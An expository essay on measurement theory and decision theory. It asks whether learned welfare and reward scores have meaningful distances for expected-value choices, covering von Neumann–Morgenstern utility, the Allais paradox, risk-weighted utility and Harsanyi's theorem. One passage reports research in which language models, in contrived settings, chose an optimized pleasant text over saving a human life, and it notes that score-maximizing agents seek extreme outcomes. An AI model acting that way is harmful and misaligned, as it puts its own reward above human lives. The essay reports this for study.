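# Are learned welfare scores cardinal enough for decisions under risk?

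## What makes a welfare score cardinal, and why does expected value need one?

A welfare score is a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone: a patient after a treatment, a user after a conversation with an assistant or, in some recent work, the AI model itself. A learned welfare score comes from a trained model, usually one fitted to many judgments of the form "this outcome is better than that one". Such judgments rank outcomes, but an agent choosing under risk commonly needs more than a ranking. The standard rule is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the score of each possible outcome by its probability, adding the products, and choosing the option with the largest total. That total depends on how far apart the scores are. Scores are cardinal when those distances are meaningful, and ordinal when only their order is. Whether scores learned from comparisons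 have meaningful distances to average depends partly on statistics and partly on what welfare is.

### Scales and the relabellings they allow

The usual classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on the question and ended in disagreement, mainly about what "measurement" means. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed to settle the matter by asking how much all the numbers on a scale can be changed before it stops serving its purpose. The fewer changes a scale allows, the more information its numbers carry. The modern name for the allowed changes is "admissible or permissible transformations" (*Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, 1996).

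| Scale | Permitted change | What carries information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any monotone transformation, that is, any relabelling that keeps the order | Order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval (cardinal) | Positive affine transformation: multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Order and ratios of differences | Celsius temperature |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | All of these, and ratios of the values themselves | Length |

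(Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, where numbers are mere labels, as on football shirts.)

On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the sizes of steps can be compared. The step from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20. In Fahrenheit the same steps are 36 and 18 degrees, still two to one. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the zero is a convention. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10, even the sizes of the steps have no meaning. The same may be true of survey answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that on a seven-point scale of agreement there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7.

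Stevens also worked out which statistics each scale supports. The item at the median of a group stays there under any relabelling that keeps the order, but the item at the mean stays there only under a linear relabelling. An expected value is a mean weighted by probabilities, so the same restriction applies. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* gives the example of a thermoscope, which only orders temperatures, so its user should not average the readings from two groups of places to infer which group is hotter.

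Stevens noted that psychologists average ordinal data all the time, against his own rule but often with fruitful results, and he thought a ban would serve no good purpose. He wrote that means on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its successive intervals are unequal. So a score can be close enough to cardinal for a given use without being strictly cardinal.

*A Happy Probability* (2024), a working paper from the Wellbeing Research Centre at Oxford, splits the cardinality of welfare scores into two conditions. Linearity means that going from 6 to 7 is the same change as going from 2 to 3. Comparability means that each step is also the same size for different people. An agent choosing for one person needs only linearity, but adding up welfare across people also requires comparability, which a separate interval scale for each person does not provide. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of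 Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, two people could agree on every preference, including those between gambles, even though the first finds some options excellent and others sheer torture while the second finds nothing very good.

### A choice that squaring reverses

Suppose a model scores three outcomes for one person: A gets 10, B gets 6 and C gets 0. The agent can choose B for sure or a lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Here the lottery gives an even chance of A or C, so its expected score is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. B scores 6, so the agent chooses B.

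Squaring every score leaves A best and C worst, so the new scores fit every comparison that the old ones fit, but the decision changes.

| | A | B | C | Even chance of A or C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | B |
| Squared | 100 | 36 | 0 | 50 | Lottery |
| Tripled, plus 7 | 37 | 25 | 7 | 22 | B |

Squaring the scores changes B's position between C and A. On the original scale, B lies 60% of the way up from C to A, so the lottery beats B only if the chance of A exceeds 0.6. After squaring, B lies 36% of the way up and the threshold falls to 0.36. The two scales therefore rank B and the lottery differently whenever the chance of A is between 0.36 and 0.6. Cubing lowers the threshold to 0.216, and taking square roots raises it to about 0.77. Some power will put B at any given point strictly between C and A. So if the agent knows only the order of the outcomes,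 then for any chance of A strictly between 0 and 1, some order-preserving scores rank B above the lottery and others rank it below.

The last row of the table shows a positive affine transformation, which leaves the choice alone, and a line of algebra shows that it always will. Write s for the old score and s′ = a·s + b for the new one, with a greater than zero. If a lottery gives outcome i with probability pᵢ, then

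E[s′] = Σ pᵢ(a·sᵢ + b) = a·Σ pᵢsᵢ + b·Σ pᵢ = a·E[s] + b,

since the probabilities sum to one. For two lotteries L and M the constant cancels:

E_L[s′] − E_M[s′] = a·(E_L[s] − E_M[s]).

Multiplying by a positive number cannot change the sign of a difference, so the same lottery still has the higher expected score. In the example, the margin grows from 1 to 3.

Conversely, a relabelling that preserves the ranking of every lottery can change only the scale's zero and unit. On the original scale, B ties with a 0.6 chance of A and a 0.4 chance of C. The relabelling must preserve this tie, so B's new score must equal 0.6 times A's new score plus 0.4 times C's. Once A and C have their new scores, the same reasoning determines the new score of every other outcome. Expected value therefore needs exactly an interval scale.

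Expected value does not need a ratio scale, but only because the additive constant b enters every option once. If one option creates five experiences and another creates two, and the agent sums the scores, then b is added five times to the first total and twice to the second, so the choice can depend on where the scale puts zero.

### When order is enough

Many decisions do not depend on the spacing between scores. If the agent knows what each action will lead to, it picks the outcome with the highest score, and squaring positive scores does not change which outcome that is.

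Some choices between lotteries are just as safe. Take one lottery with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, and another with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first has the better chance of reaching A (0.5 against 0.4) and the better chance of reaching at least B (0.8 against 0.7). It wins on the original scores, by 6.8 to 5.8, and on the squared ones, by 60.8 to 50.8. The reason becomes visible when one writes expected value as a climb from the bottom:

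E[s] = s(C) + [s(B) − s(C)] · P(B or better) + [s(A) − s(B)] · P(A).

Both brackets are positive under any scores that respect the order. So if one lottery has at least as good a chance as another of reaching each level, it has at least as high an expected value, whatever the size of the steps. This relation between the lotteries is called first-order stochastic dominance.

In the squaring example, neither option dominates. B for sure gives a higher probability of getting at least B (1 against 0.5), and the lottery gives a higher probability of getting A (0.5 against 0). The choice depends on whether the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A. Those steps are 6 and 4 in the original scores but 36 and 64 in the squared scores, and a ranking doesn't determine which pair is right.

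### Learned scores and reward models

The most common learned scores of this kind come from reward models, which are networks that score another system's outputs. Developers then train that system to produce outputs that score highly. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the main methods for fitting language models to human preferences all rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of a person preferring one response to another equal the difference between the two responses' scores. Some of these methods fit the scores explicitly, while others leave them implicit.

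Training then raises the average score over many prompts. That average is an expected value over the distribution of prompts, so the spacing between scores matters even when the task involves no obvious gamble. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt and Model B does slightly better on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements 0.2 each, A is far better, which the win count doesn't show. They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can select the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often such algorithms fail on real preferences.

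Changing the spacing between reward scores can change the model trained on them, even when the ranking of outputs stays the same. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a monotone transformation, which preserves the ranking but makes improving a poor output count for more than improving a good one. Language models trained this way to be both helpful and harmless did substantially better than those trained on the raw scores. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a more exact result for training that also penalises drift from a reference model. The best policy then weights each output by its probability under the reference model times exp(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, so the gaps between scores fix the odds between outputs. Respacing the scores in this setting therefore changes the goal, and the paper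 proves that one particular respacing has the same optimal policy as an objective that credits the best of k attempts instead of a single attempt.

Converting rewards to percentiles still imposes an arbitrary spacing. *InfAlign* (2024) calibrates each reward against the outputs of the base model, so that those outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no increasing transformation of the raw scores affects the result. Moving an output from the 50th percentile to the 60th then counts as much as moving it from the 90th to the 100th, whether or not the two changes improve welfare by the same amount.

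In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Richard Ren and colleagues made language models choose which of two experiences left them happier, and converted the choices into welfare scores with a zero point between good and bad. Positive personal reflection scores +2.30, coding +0.70, a user in crisis −1.34 and a jailbreak attempt (a user trying to get past the model's safeguards) −1.63. Suppose an agent uses these scores to choose between a certain coding session and an even chance of personal reflection or a user in crisis. The lottery averages 0.48, so the agent chooses coding. If personal reflection scored 3.00 instead of 2.30, the ranking of experiences would stay the same, but the lottery would average 0.83 and the agent would choose it instead. The project's own index of how happy models are avoids this problem because it reports the share of experiences that are not negative, which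 depends on where zero is but not on how far scores are from it.

### Three questions about the spacing

A list of which outcome beat which does not fix the spacing between scores, because cubing every score would leave their order unchanged. By Stevens's test, a scale that still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values is not an interval scale. The Bradley–Terry model gets distances by assuming how a gap in score turns into a frequency of choice, and the Thurstone model, which Ren and colleagues used, makes a different assumption. Thermometers raised a similar problem. The physicist Ernst Mach observed that the fluids used in thermometers expand at different and nonlinearly related rates, and concluded that there is no fact about which expands evenly until someone picks a standard. The assumed curve behind a learned score might be a convention of this sort, or further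 data might be able to test it.

A welfare score can have meaningful distances and still measure the wrong quantity. At least three quantities could set the distances, and each could form a valid interval scale while disagreeing with the others. The first is willingness to gamble. If someone is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later gave axioms under which it works. The second is felt intensity, which is how much better one outcome is for the person, apart from any attitude to risk. The third is how easily people can tell options apart. Gustav Fechner built a scale of sensation in 1860 by treating every just noticeable difference as an equal step, and a score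 derived from how reliably people pick one option over another resembles his. This is worrying for welfare because people can choose just as reliably when the stakes are very different. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice.

It is even less clear what welfare scores measure when they are for AI models. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reports that across 42 models, the scores Ren and colleagues fitted to pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.47 with the models' ratings of their own happiness from 1 to 7. The scores and ratings could be noisy measures of the same quantity, or they could measure two related quantities. Williams argues that existing tests do not adequately separate pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences,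 value judgments or role-play. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applies the gambling standard by comparing the utilities it fits to models' choices with those models' preferences between lotteries.

A learned welfare score needs accurate distances between the outcomes an agent has to weigh, but it can be inaccurate elsewhere. If B is truly 60% of the way from C to A and the learned score puts it at 55%, an agent choosing between B for certain and a gamble between A and C errs only when the chance of A is between 0.55 and 0.6. But an agent built to maximise a score will seek extreme outcomes, which may be unlike any in the comparisons used to learn the score. The Center for AI Safety deliberately searched for such extremes by training short texts that models would rate as maximally pleasant. In contrived settings, models chose such a text over saving a human life.

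## What does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establish?

Willingness to gamble is more closely linked to expected value than felt intensity or ease of discrimination is. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, one can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. These numbers are the person's vNM utilities, and they form an interval scale. The proof builds the scale from the person's preferences, so it also shows which preferences determine the distances between outcomes on it.

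### The four axioms

Write L ≽ M when a person finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, L ≻ M when the person strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M when the person is indifferent. Write pL + (1 − p)M for a lottery that gives L with probability p and M otherwise. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. In the notation of this section, the axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) are these:

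| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two lotteries | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in circles | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides changes nothing | L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above 0 |

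The theorem's setup also assumes that only the probabilities of the final outcomes matter, so a coin flip that leads to another coin flip is the same lottery as a single draw with the same overall chances.

Transitivity has the best-known defence. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C should be willing to trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to get back to A. They could repeat this cycle, losing money each time. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory raises the question of whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If preference just means what a person picks when forced to pick, completeness holds automatically. This matters for learned scores because annotators who must name a winner will appear to have complete preferences whether or not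 they do.

Continuity implies that a small enough chance of even a terrible outcome is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds, but they would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill. Some formal versions of the precautionary principle drop continuity, so that avoiding a catastrophe takes priority over any lesser gain. An ordinary utility scale with one real number per outcome cannot represent such preferences.

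### Building the scale with standard gambles

The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction sets u(A) = 1 for the best outcome, A, and u(C) = 0 for the worst, C. For any outcome x in between, the person faces a standard gamble, which is a choice between x for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, with p adjusted until the person is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists, and the construction sets u(x) = p.

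The proof uses independence twice, first to show that only one value of p is possible. For example, one lottery might give A with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, and both give C otherwise. They share a 0.6 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, and differ only in the remaining 0.1, which gives A in the first lottery and C in the second. Independence lets us ignore the shared part, so the first lottery is better because A is better than C. In the same way, a higher chance of A is always better, so x cannot be exactly as good as two lotteries with different chances of A.

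Its second job is substitution. Suppose that the person is indifferent between B and a 0.6 chance of A, and between a further outcome D and a 0.3 chance of A. Now consider an even chance of B or D. Independence allows each prize to give way to the gamble that the person finds equally good, without changing how good the whole lottery is. The result is a two-stage lottery in which only A and C can finally occur, and the overall chance of A is

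0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.

That sum is also the expected utility of the original lottery. The same substitution shows that any lottery giving outcome xᵢ with probability qᵢ is exactly as good as a Σ qᵢu(xᵢ) chance of getting A. Since a higher chance of A is always better, the person must rank all lotteries by expected utility.

With n outcomes, n − 2 indifference probabilities are enough to rank every lottery over them, so the person's two answers rank every lottery over A, B, C and D. For example, a lottery with chances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for A, B and C has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.44. This is slightly less than the expected utility of an even chance of B or D, so the person must prefer the even chance. The ranking A, B, D, C alone could not have determined this preference, because neither lottery dominates the other.

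### Why only the zero and the unit are free

The earlier argument from B's tie with a lottery over A and C extends to every outcome. If v is another assignment of numbers whose expected value matches the person's preferences, it must give x the same value as a u(x) chance of A and a 1 − u(x) chance of C:

v(x) = u(x)·v(A) + [1 − u(x)]·v(C) = [v(A) − v(C)]·u(x) + v(C).

The bracket v(A) − v(C) is positive because A is better than C, so v is a positive affine transformation of u.

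The proof assumes that lotteries are ranked by the expected value of v, just as they are by the expected value of u. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that the same preferences can be represented in other ways. If expected utility E[u] ranks the lotteries correctly, so does exp(E[u]), because exp is increasing. One could therefore define the utility of an outcome as v = exp(u) and rank lotteries by the probability-weighted geometric mean of v. Every choice would be the same, although v is not an affine transformation of u. Baccelli and Mongin call vNM utility "relatively cardinal", meaning that it is unique up to its zero and unit for a given format of representation, here the expected value. An agent that averages scores already uses that format, so relative cardinality is enough for it.

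### What the theorem needs as input

The theorem derives a scale from preferences between lotteries. An agent with a learned welfare score does the reverse, using a scale to form preferences between lotteries. This works if the scale itself came from choices between lotteries, as it does with standard gambles. But if the data consist only of comparisons between sure outcomes, the continuity and independence axioms have no lotteries to apply to, and completeness and transitivity alone yield an ordinal scale. Fitting a curve to the comparisons may produce definite distances between outcomes, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to average the resulting scores.

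An interval scale does not require lotteries. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt derived one from comparisons between changes, such as the judgment that going from x to w is a bigger improvement than going from z to y. Alt's axioms do not involve risk, so they do not by themselves imply that anyone should maximise expected value on that scale.

Lottery preferences are also difficult to collect. The theorem covers every mixture of every outcome, and the philosopher Patrick Suppes complained that it assumed unrealistically large sets of options and comparisons. Suppes also doubted that people take a stated probability at face value, which matters because a standard gamble uses that probability to calculate the utility. In a 1954 experiment that Baccelli and Mongin describe, Donald Davidson, Suppes and Sidney Siegel needed an event that people treated as having exactly even odds. Coins and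 ordinary dice didn't work because participants seemed to prefer betting on one side of a coin, or on odd or even numbers. The experimenters eventually used a die marked with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ, and offered gambles over small gains and losses of money. Suppes later concluded that the data still did not settle whether people maximise expected utility.

### The dispute over the word "cardinal"

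The theorem uses preferences alone to derive a utility function with meaningful distances between its values. When it appeared, economists had spent about forty years removing cardinal utility from their subject. Vilfredo Pareto and later John Hicks had shown that the theory of consumer demand needs only a ranking of baskets of goods. Preference itself came to mean a ranking, so in Baccelli and Mongin's example, it no longer made sense to say that someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than they prefer tea to herbal tea.

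Some economists thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern had revived the older economists' measure of satisfaction. Daniel Ellsberg rejected this reading in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954). The older economists had relied on introspection about riskless satisfaction, whereas the new index came from choices between gambles. Different procedures can give different numbers, so successfully predicting choices between gambles would not make the index a measure of satisfaction.

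Baumol (1958) similarly argued in *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* that the index is meant to predict how someone will rank lottery tickets and does not measure how intensely they enjoy the prizes. He wrote that in the older sense the index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure" (quoted on Econlib).

A simple case shows what was at issue. If someone prefers B for certain to an even chance of A or C, then

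u(B) > ½u(A) + ½u(C), which is the same as u(B) − u(C) > u(A) − u(B).

The second inequality only rearranges the first, which describes a choice between gambles. It doesn't show that the person gains more welfare in going from C to B than in going from B to A. Any conclusion about gains in welfare needs a further premise, such as Bernoulli's hypothesis that vNM utility measures welfare itself.

Baccelli and Mongin find mistakes in several interpretations of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Those who saw it as a return of the old utility overlooked that it only represents preferences. Some of those who called it a new kind of cardinal utility wrongly thought that its uniqueness did not depend on taking expectations. Those who called it ordinal missed that it obeys a stricter uniqueness condition than an arbitrary ordinal scale.

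The dispute continues. The economist David Friedman's *In Defense of Cardinal Utility* argues that vNM utility gives some knowledge of how people will choose under uncertainty and that ordinal utility gives none. This is slightly too strong, since a ranking of outcomes does settle choices in which one lottery dominates. Moscati's (2023) book on the history and methodology of expected utility reports that many of these questions remain unsettled, including whether utility corresponds to anything in the mind.

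### The Allais paradox

The dispute about "cardinal" took the axioms for granted, but they had critics too. Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic of expected utility theory, as Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, recounts, although Samuelson was defending the independence axiom by 1952. The following year the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case against it. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, and two separate choices:

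| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. To see that no vNM utility fits this pattern, set u($0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, and let m be the utility of $1 million. Taking the safe option in the first choice requires

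m > 0.89m + 0.10, so 0.11m > 0.10 and m > 10/11.

Taking the risky option in the second requires

0.10 > 0.11m, so m < 10/11.

The two cannot both hold. The table also shows that independence is the axiom that fails. Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option the person takes, so by independence they should not affect the decision. Without that column, the two choices are identical.

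This person's choices don't give $1 million a single position on a utility scale. One choice implies that it lies more than 91% of the way from $0 to $5 million, and the other implies that it lies lower. The same pattern occurs with smaller prizes: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500 in which many people choose the same way.

One can call these preferences irrational, redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit the axioms, or give up expected utility as the standard of rational choice. The philosopher Lara Buchak does the last of these in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

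### A cardinal scale without plain expectation

Buchak's theory begins from the sum that writes expected value as a climb from the worst outcome, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) also uses to introduce it. Before multiplying each step by the probability of getting at least that far, Buchak passes that probability through a risk function r. For three outcomes,

REU = u(C) + [u(B) − u(C)] · r(P(B or better)) + [u(A) − u(B)] · r(P(A)).

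REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A convex function such as r(p) = p² gives less weight to improvements that the person is unlikely to reach. John Quiggin had proposed a formally identical rule in 1982 as "anticipated utility". Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Quiggin meant the rule to describe how people choose, while Buchak meant it as an account of how they may rationally choose. Economists call such theories rank-dependent because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the lottery's possible outcomes.

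This rule can produce Allais's pattern. Let r(p) = p², and let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. In the first choice, the safe option is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the safe option ranks higher. In the second, the safer option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the riskier one is worth 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02, so the riskier option ranks higher.

The main philosophical argument for a separate risk function is that people can have different reasons for avoiding a gamble. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, one person loves coffee but cannot tolerate a second cup. Another enjoys every cup equally but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very good prospect. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. Under expected utility theory, both must be described as getting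 less from the second cup than the first, which is false of the second person. The economist Matthew Rabin also proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Cautious choices over small stakes therefore seem to need an explanation other than the curvature of the utility function.

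Risk-weighted theories still need an interval scale. Easwaran shows that an affine change to the utilities preserves every comparison between gambles, and Buchak's own axioms fix utility up to exactly such changes, along with a unique risk function r. But these theories change how to interpret a standard gamble. If someone is indifferent between B and a gamble with a chance p of A and otherwise C, the utility of B is r(p) instead of p. Suppose B lies 60% of the way from C to A for someone with r(p) = p². That person is indifferent when p² = 0.6, or p ≈ 0.775, and an analyst who assumes expected utility will record 0.775 as the utility of B. This error also affects other choices. An agent averaging the recorded scores would treat an even chance of A or B as equal to a 0.887 chance of A, whereas the person finds it equal to only a 0.837 chance.

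An observer can use other gambles to recover the utilities without knowing r. Suppose x₀, x₁ and x₂ are all better than Q and R, and someone is indifferent between an even chance of x₁ or R and an even chance of x₀ or Q. Suppose they are also indifferent between an even chance of x₂ or R and an even chance of x₁ or Q. Each indifference gives an equation in which the better prize of each gamble has weight r(½) and the worse one has weight 1 − r(½). Subtracting one equation from the other gives u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀), whatever the value of r(½).

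### The reply from expected utility theory

Many defenders of expected utility find independence more convincing than Allais's pattern. If two options pay the same on tickets 12–100, it is hard to see why that payment should affect the choice between them.

Another reply keeps both the axiom and the preferences by redescribing the outcomes. Getting $0 after turning down a certain million involves regret, so it is worse than an ordinary $0, and once the two have different utilities the contradiction disappears. Many people may well feel this regret. But enough redescription could reconcile any choices with the theory, so its defenders need some limit on which differences count. Redescription also complicates a learned score, which would have to rate each outcome together with whatever the person had given up to get it.

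The most discussed argument concerns choices over time. Suppose the person learns whether the ticket is among the first eleven before choosing. If it is, both of Allais's problems become the same choice, between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Whichever option the person takes conflicts with one of the two original preferences. With the numbers above, the 10/11 chance is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, compared with 1 for the safe option, so the person abandons the safe option they preferred before the news. Viewed from the start, the free information lowers the prospect's value from 1 to 0.9901, so the person would pay a little not to have it. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967.

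Defenders of risk-weighted utility either deny that their theory has such consequences or accept them as reasonable. The argument assumes that after the news the person ignores what the other 89 tickets would have paid, and someone who can make a plan and keep to it need not switch. An artificial agent's designers can avoid the problem by choosing r(p) = p, but they cannot choose r for the people whose answers supply the scores. If those people do not follow expected utility, the distances between the scores may be distorted, even when the agent using them follows expected utility perfectly.

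## Does the utility revealed by gambles measure how good outcomes are?

If someone's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, their choices between gambles determine where each outcome falls on a utility scale. The distances between outcomes on that scale could still differ from the distances in welfare. Bernoulli's hypothesis is the claim that the two match. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, names it after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have assumed this in 1738.

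If the hypothesis is true, a gamble is exactly as good for someone as getting its expected welfare for sure. Broome finds this implausible on its face. If the goodness of a day depended only on the hours someone spent thinking about philosophy, the hypothesis would make one hour for certain exactly as good as an even chance of two hours or none, but the certain hour may well be better. Bernoulli had shown that expected utility theory lets people turn down a fair gamble over money. Letting them turn down a fair gamble over welfare is a small extension, but apparently nobody made it for two centuries.

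### One indifference, three explanations

Suppose someone is indifferent between outcome B for sure and an even chance of A or C. The standard gamble puts B halfway between C and A. Suppose also that the person's welfare would be 100 in A, 25 in B and 0 in C. Their vNM utility may then be the square root of their welfare, which gives A a utility of 10, B a utility of 5 and C a utility of 0. This would explain the indifference, because the gamble's expected utility is also 5. But going from B to A raises welfare three times as much as going from C to B, although the two steps are equal in utility. The gamble offers an expected welfare of 50, and this person would give up half of that to avoid the risk.

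A believer in Bernoulli's hypothesis concludes from the same indifference that B's welfare is 50 and that the person has no aversion to risk in welfare. Further gambles won't settle the disagreement, because the believer predicts the same choices as someone who uses the square root of welfare, but calls that square root "welfare".

A third explanation comes from rank-dependent theories such as Buchak's. With the risk function r(p) = p², an even chance of A gets a weight of ¼, so it is worth ¼ × 100 = 25. Utility then equals welfare, and the risk aversion comes from the weights. This gives the same values as square-root utility for every gamble between A and C, since both make a chance p of A as good as a sure welfare of 100p². The two differ on other gambles, such as an even chance of A or B, which is worth a sure welfare of 56.25 with square-root utility and 43.75 with the risk function.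 Choices can therefore show whether people reweight probabilities, but they can't show whether utility is welfare for people who maximise expected utility.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the objection to it

This matters a great deal for adding up welfare across people. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result now known as the aggregation theorem. Suppose that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, and that a social observer's do as well. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the observer is indifferent too, which is a weak form of the Pareto principle. As Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the result, the observer's utility is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

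u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

By the Pareto condition, the observer's valuation of a lottery can depend only on each person's expected utility. Mixing two lotteries averages each person's expected utility and must also average the observer's, so the observer's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities plus a constant. With a stronger Pareto condition, under which the observer prefers a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive.

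Harsanyi took the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of people's welfare. The theorem doesn't make the weights equal, and doing so would require a way to compare units of utility between people. But even with equal weights, Harsanyi's observer may not rank outcomes by total welfare. Suppose two people both have the square-root utilities above. An outcome that gives each of them a welfare of 25 has a total utility of 5 + 5 = 10, and one that gives 100 to one person and 0 to the other has a total utility of 10 + 0 = 10. The observer is therefore indifferent between them, but a utilitarian would prefer the second, because its total welfare is 100 rather than 50.

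In a 1951 passage that Broome quotes, Kenneth Arrow says that treating vNM utility as the measure of welfare would let "the tastes of individuals for gambling" govern the distribution of income. Amartya Sen later raised the same difficulty against Harsanyi, and John Weymark developed it. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) distinguish two objections. Sen objects that classical utilitarians had their own idea of welfare, unconnected with risk, and that nothing in the theorem shows that vNM utility measures it. He concluded that the theorem yields "only linearity". Weymark objects that even the linearity is partly a matter of presentation. As in Baccelli and Mongin's example for one person, the utilities could be replaced by their exponentials, whose product gives the same social ranking as the sum of the original utilities.

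Harsanyi replied that a vNM utility function serves mainly to indicate how much subjective importance a person gives to various goals. Broome thinks this reply rests on a confusion about the word "utility", which economists use both for a person's good and for any function that represents that person's preferences.

### Three replies on Harsanyi's behalf

Broome nevertheless thinks Harsanyi could have drawn a much better argument from his own theorem. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) defends Bernoulli's hypothesis by connecting how we weigh goods between possible outcomes, between people and between times in a life. In Harsanyi's theorem, the same numbers are used to weigh goods between possible outcomes and between people. If "how much better" means only how much something counts in such weighing, then utility measures good. The argument will not persuade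 someone who thinks they already know, from experience, how much better one outcome is than another, but Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of this kind.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, uses that doubt to explain the whole dispute. Suppose someone moving cubic packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until we decide whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similarly imprecise before decision theory. People agreed roughly on which lives were better, but their usage didn't fix what "twice the improvement" meant. Harsanyi in effect chose one way of making the word precise, then showed that utilitarianism, understood that way, follows from the axioms. On this view, the Sen–Weymark critique is a "semantic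 storm in a teacup", a minor dispute about what a word means.

Greaves considers three ways to build a welfare scale that does not depend on gambles. The first is to count the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states. The second is to use whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness, such as a rate of neural firing. The third is to find separate dimensions of a good life whose contributions add up. Each needs doubtful assumptions. For instance, there might be many distinguishable steps between two states that seem about equally good. Greaves therefore tentatively concludes that "well-being" more plausibly either meant something that matches vNM utility or had no settled meaning.

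This is a good reply to the charge that Harsanyi made a mistake, but it is less helpful for building an agent, because the agent will act differently depending on which meaning its designers choose. Greaves also accepts as a platitude that $100 does more for someone on the breadline than for someone comfortably off. Such judgments already put some limits on the distances between outcomes, and if people could make them consistently and in enough detail, the judgments would supply a scale independent of gambles.

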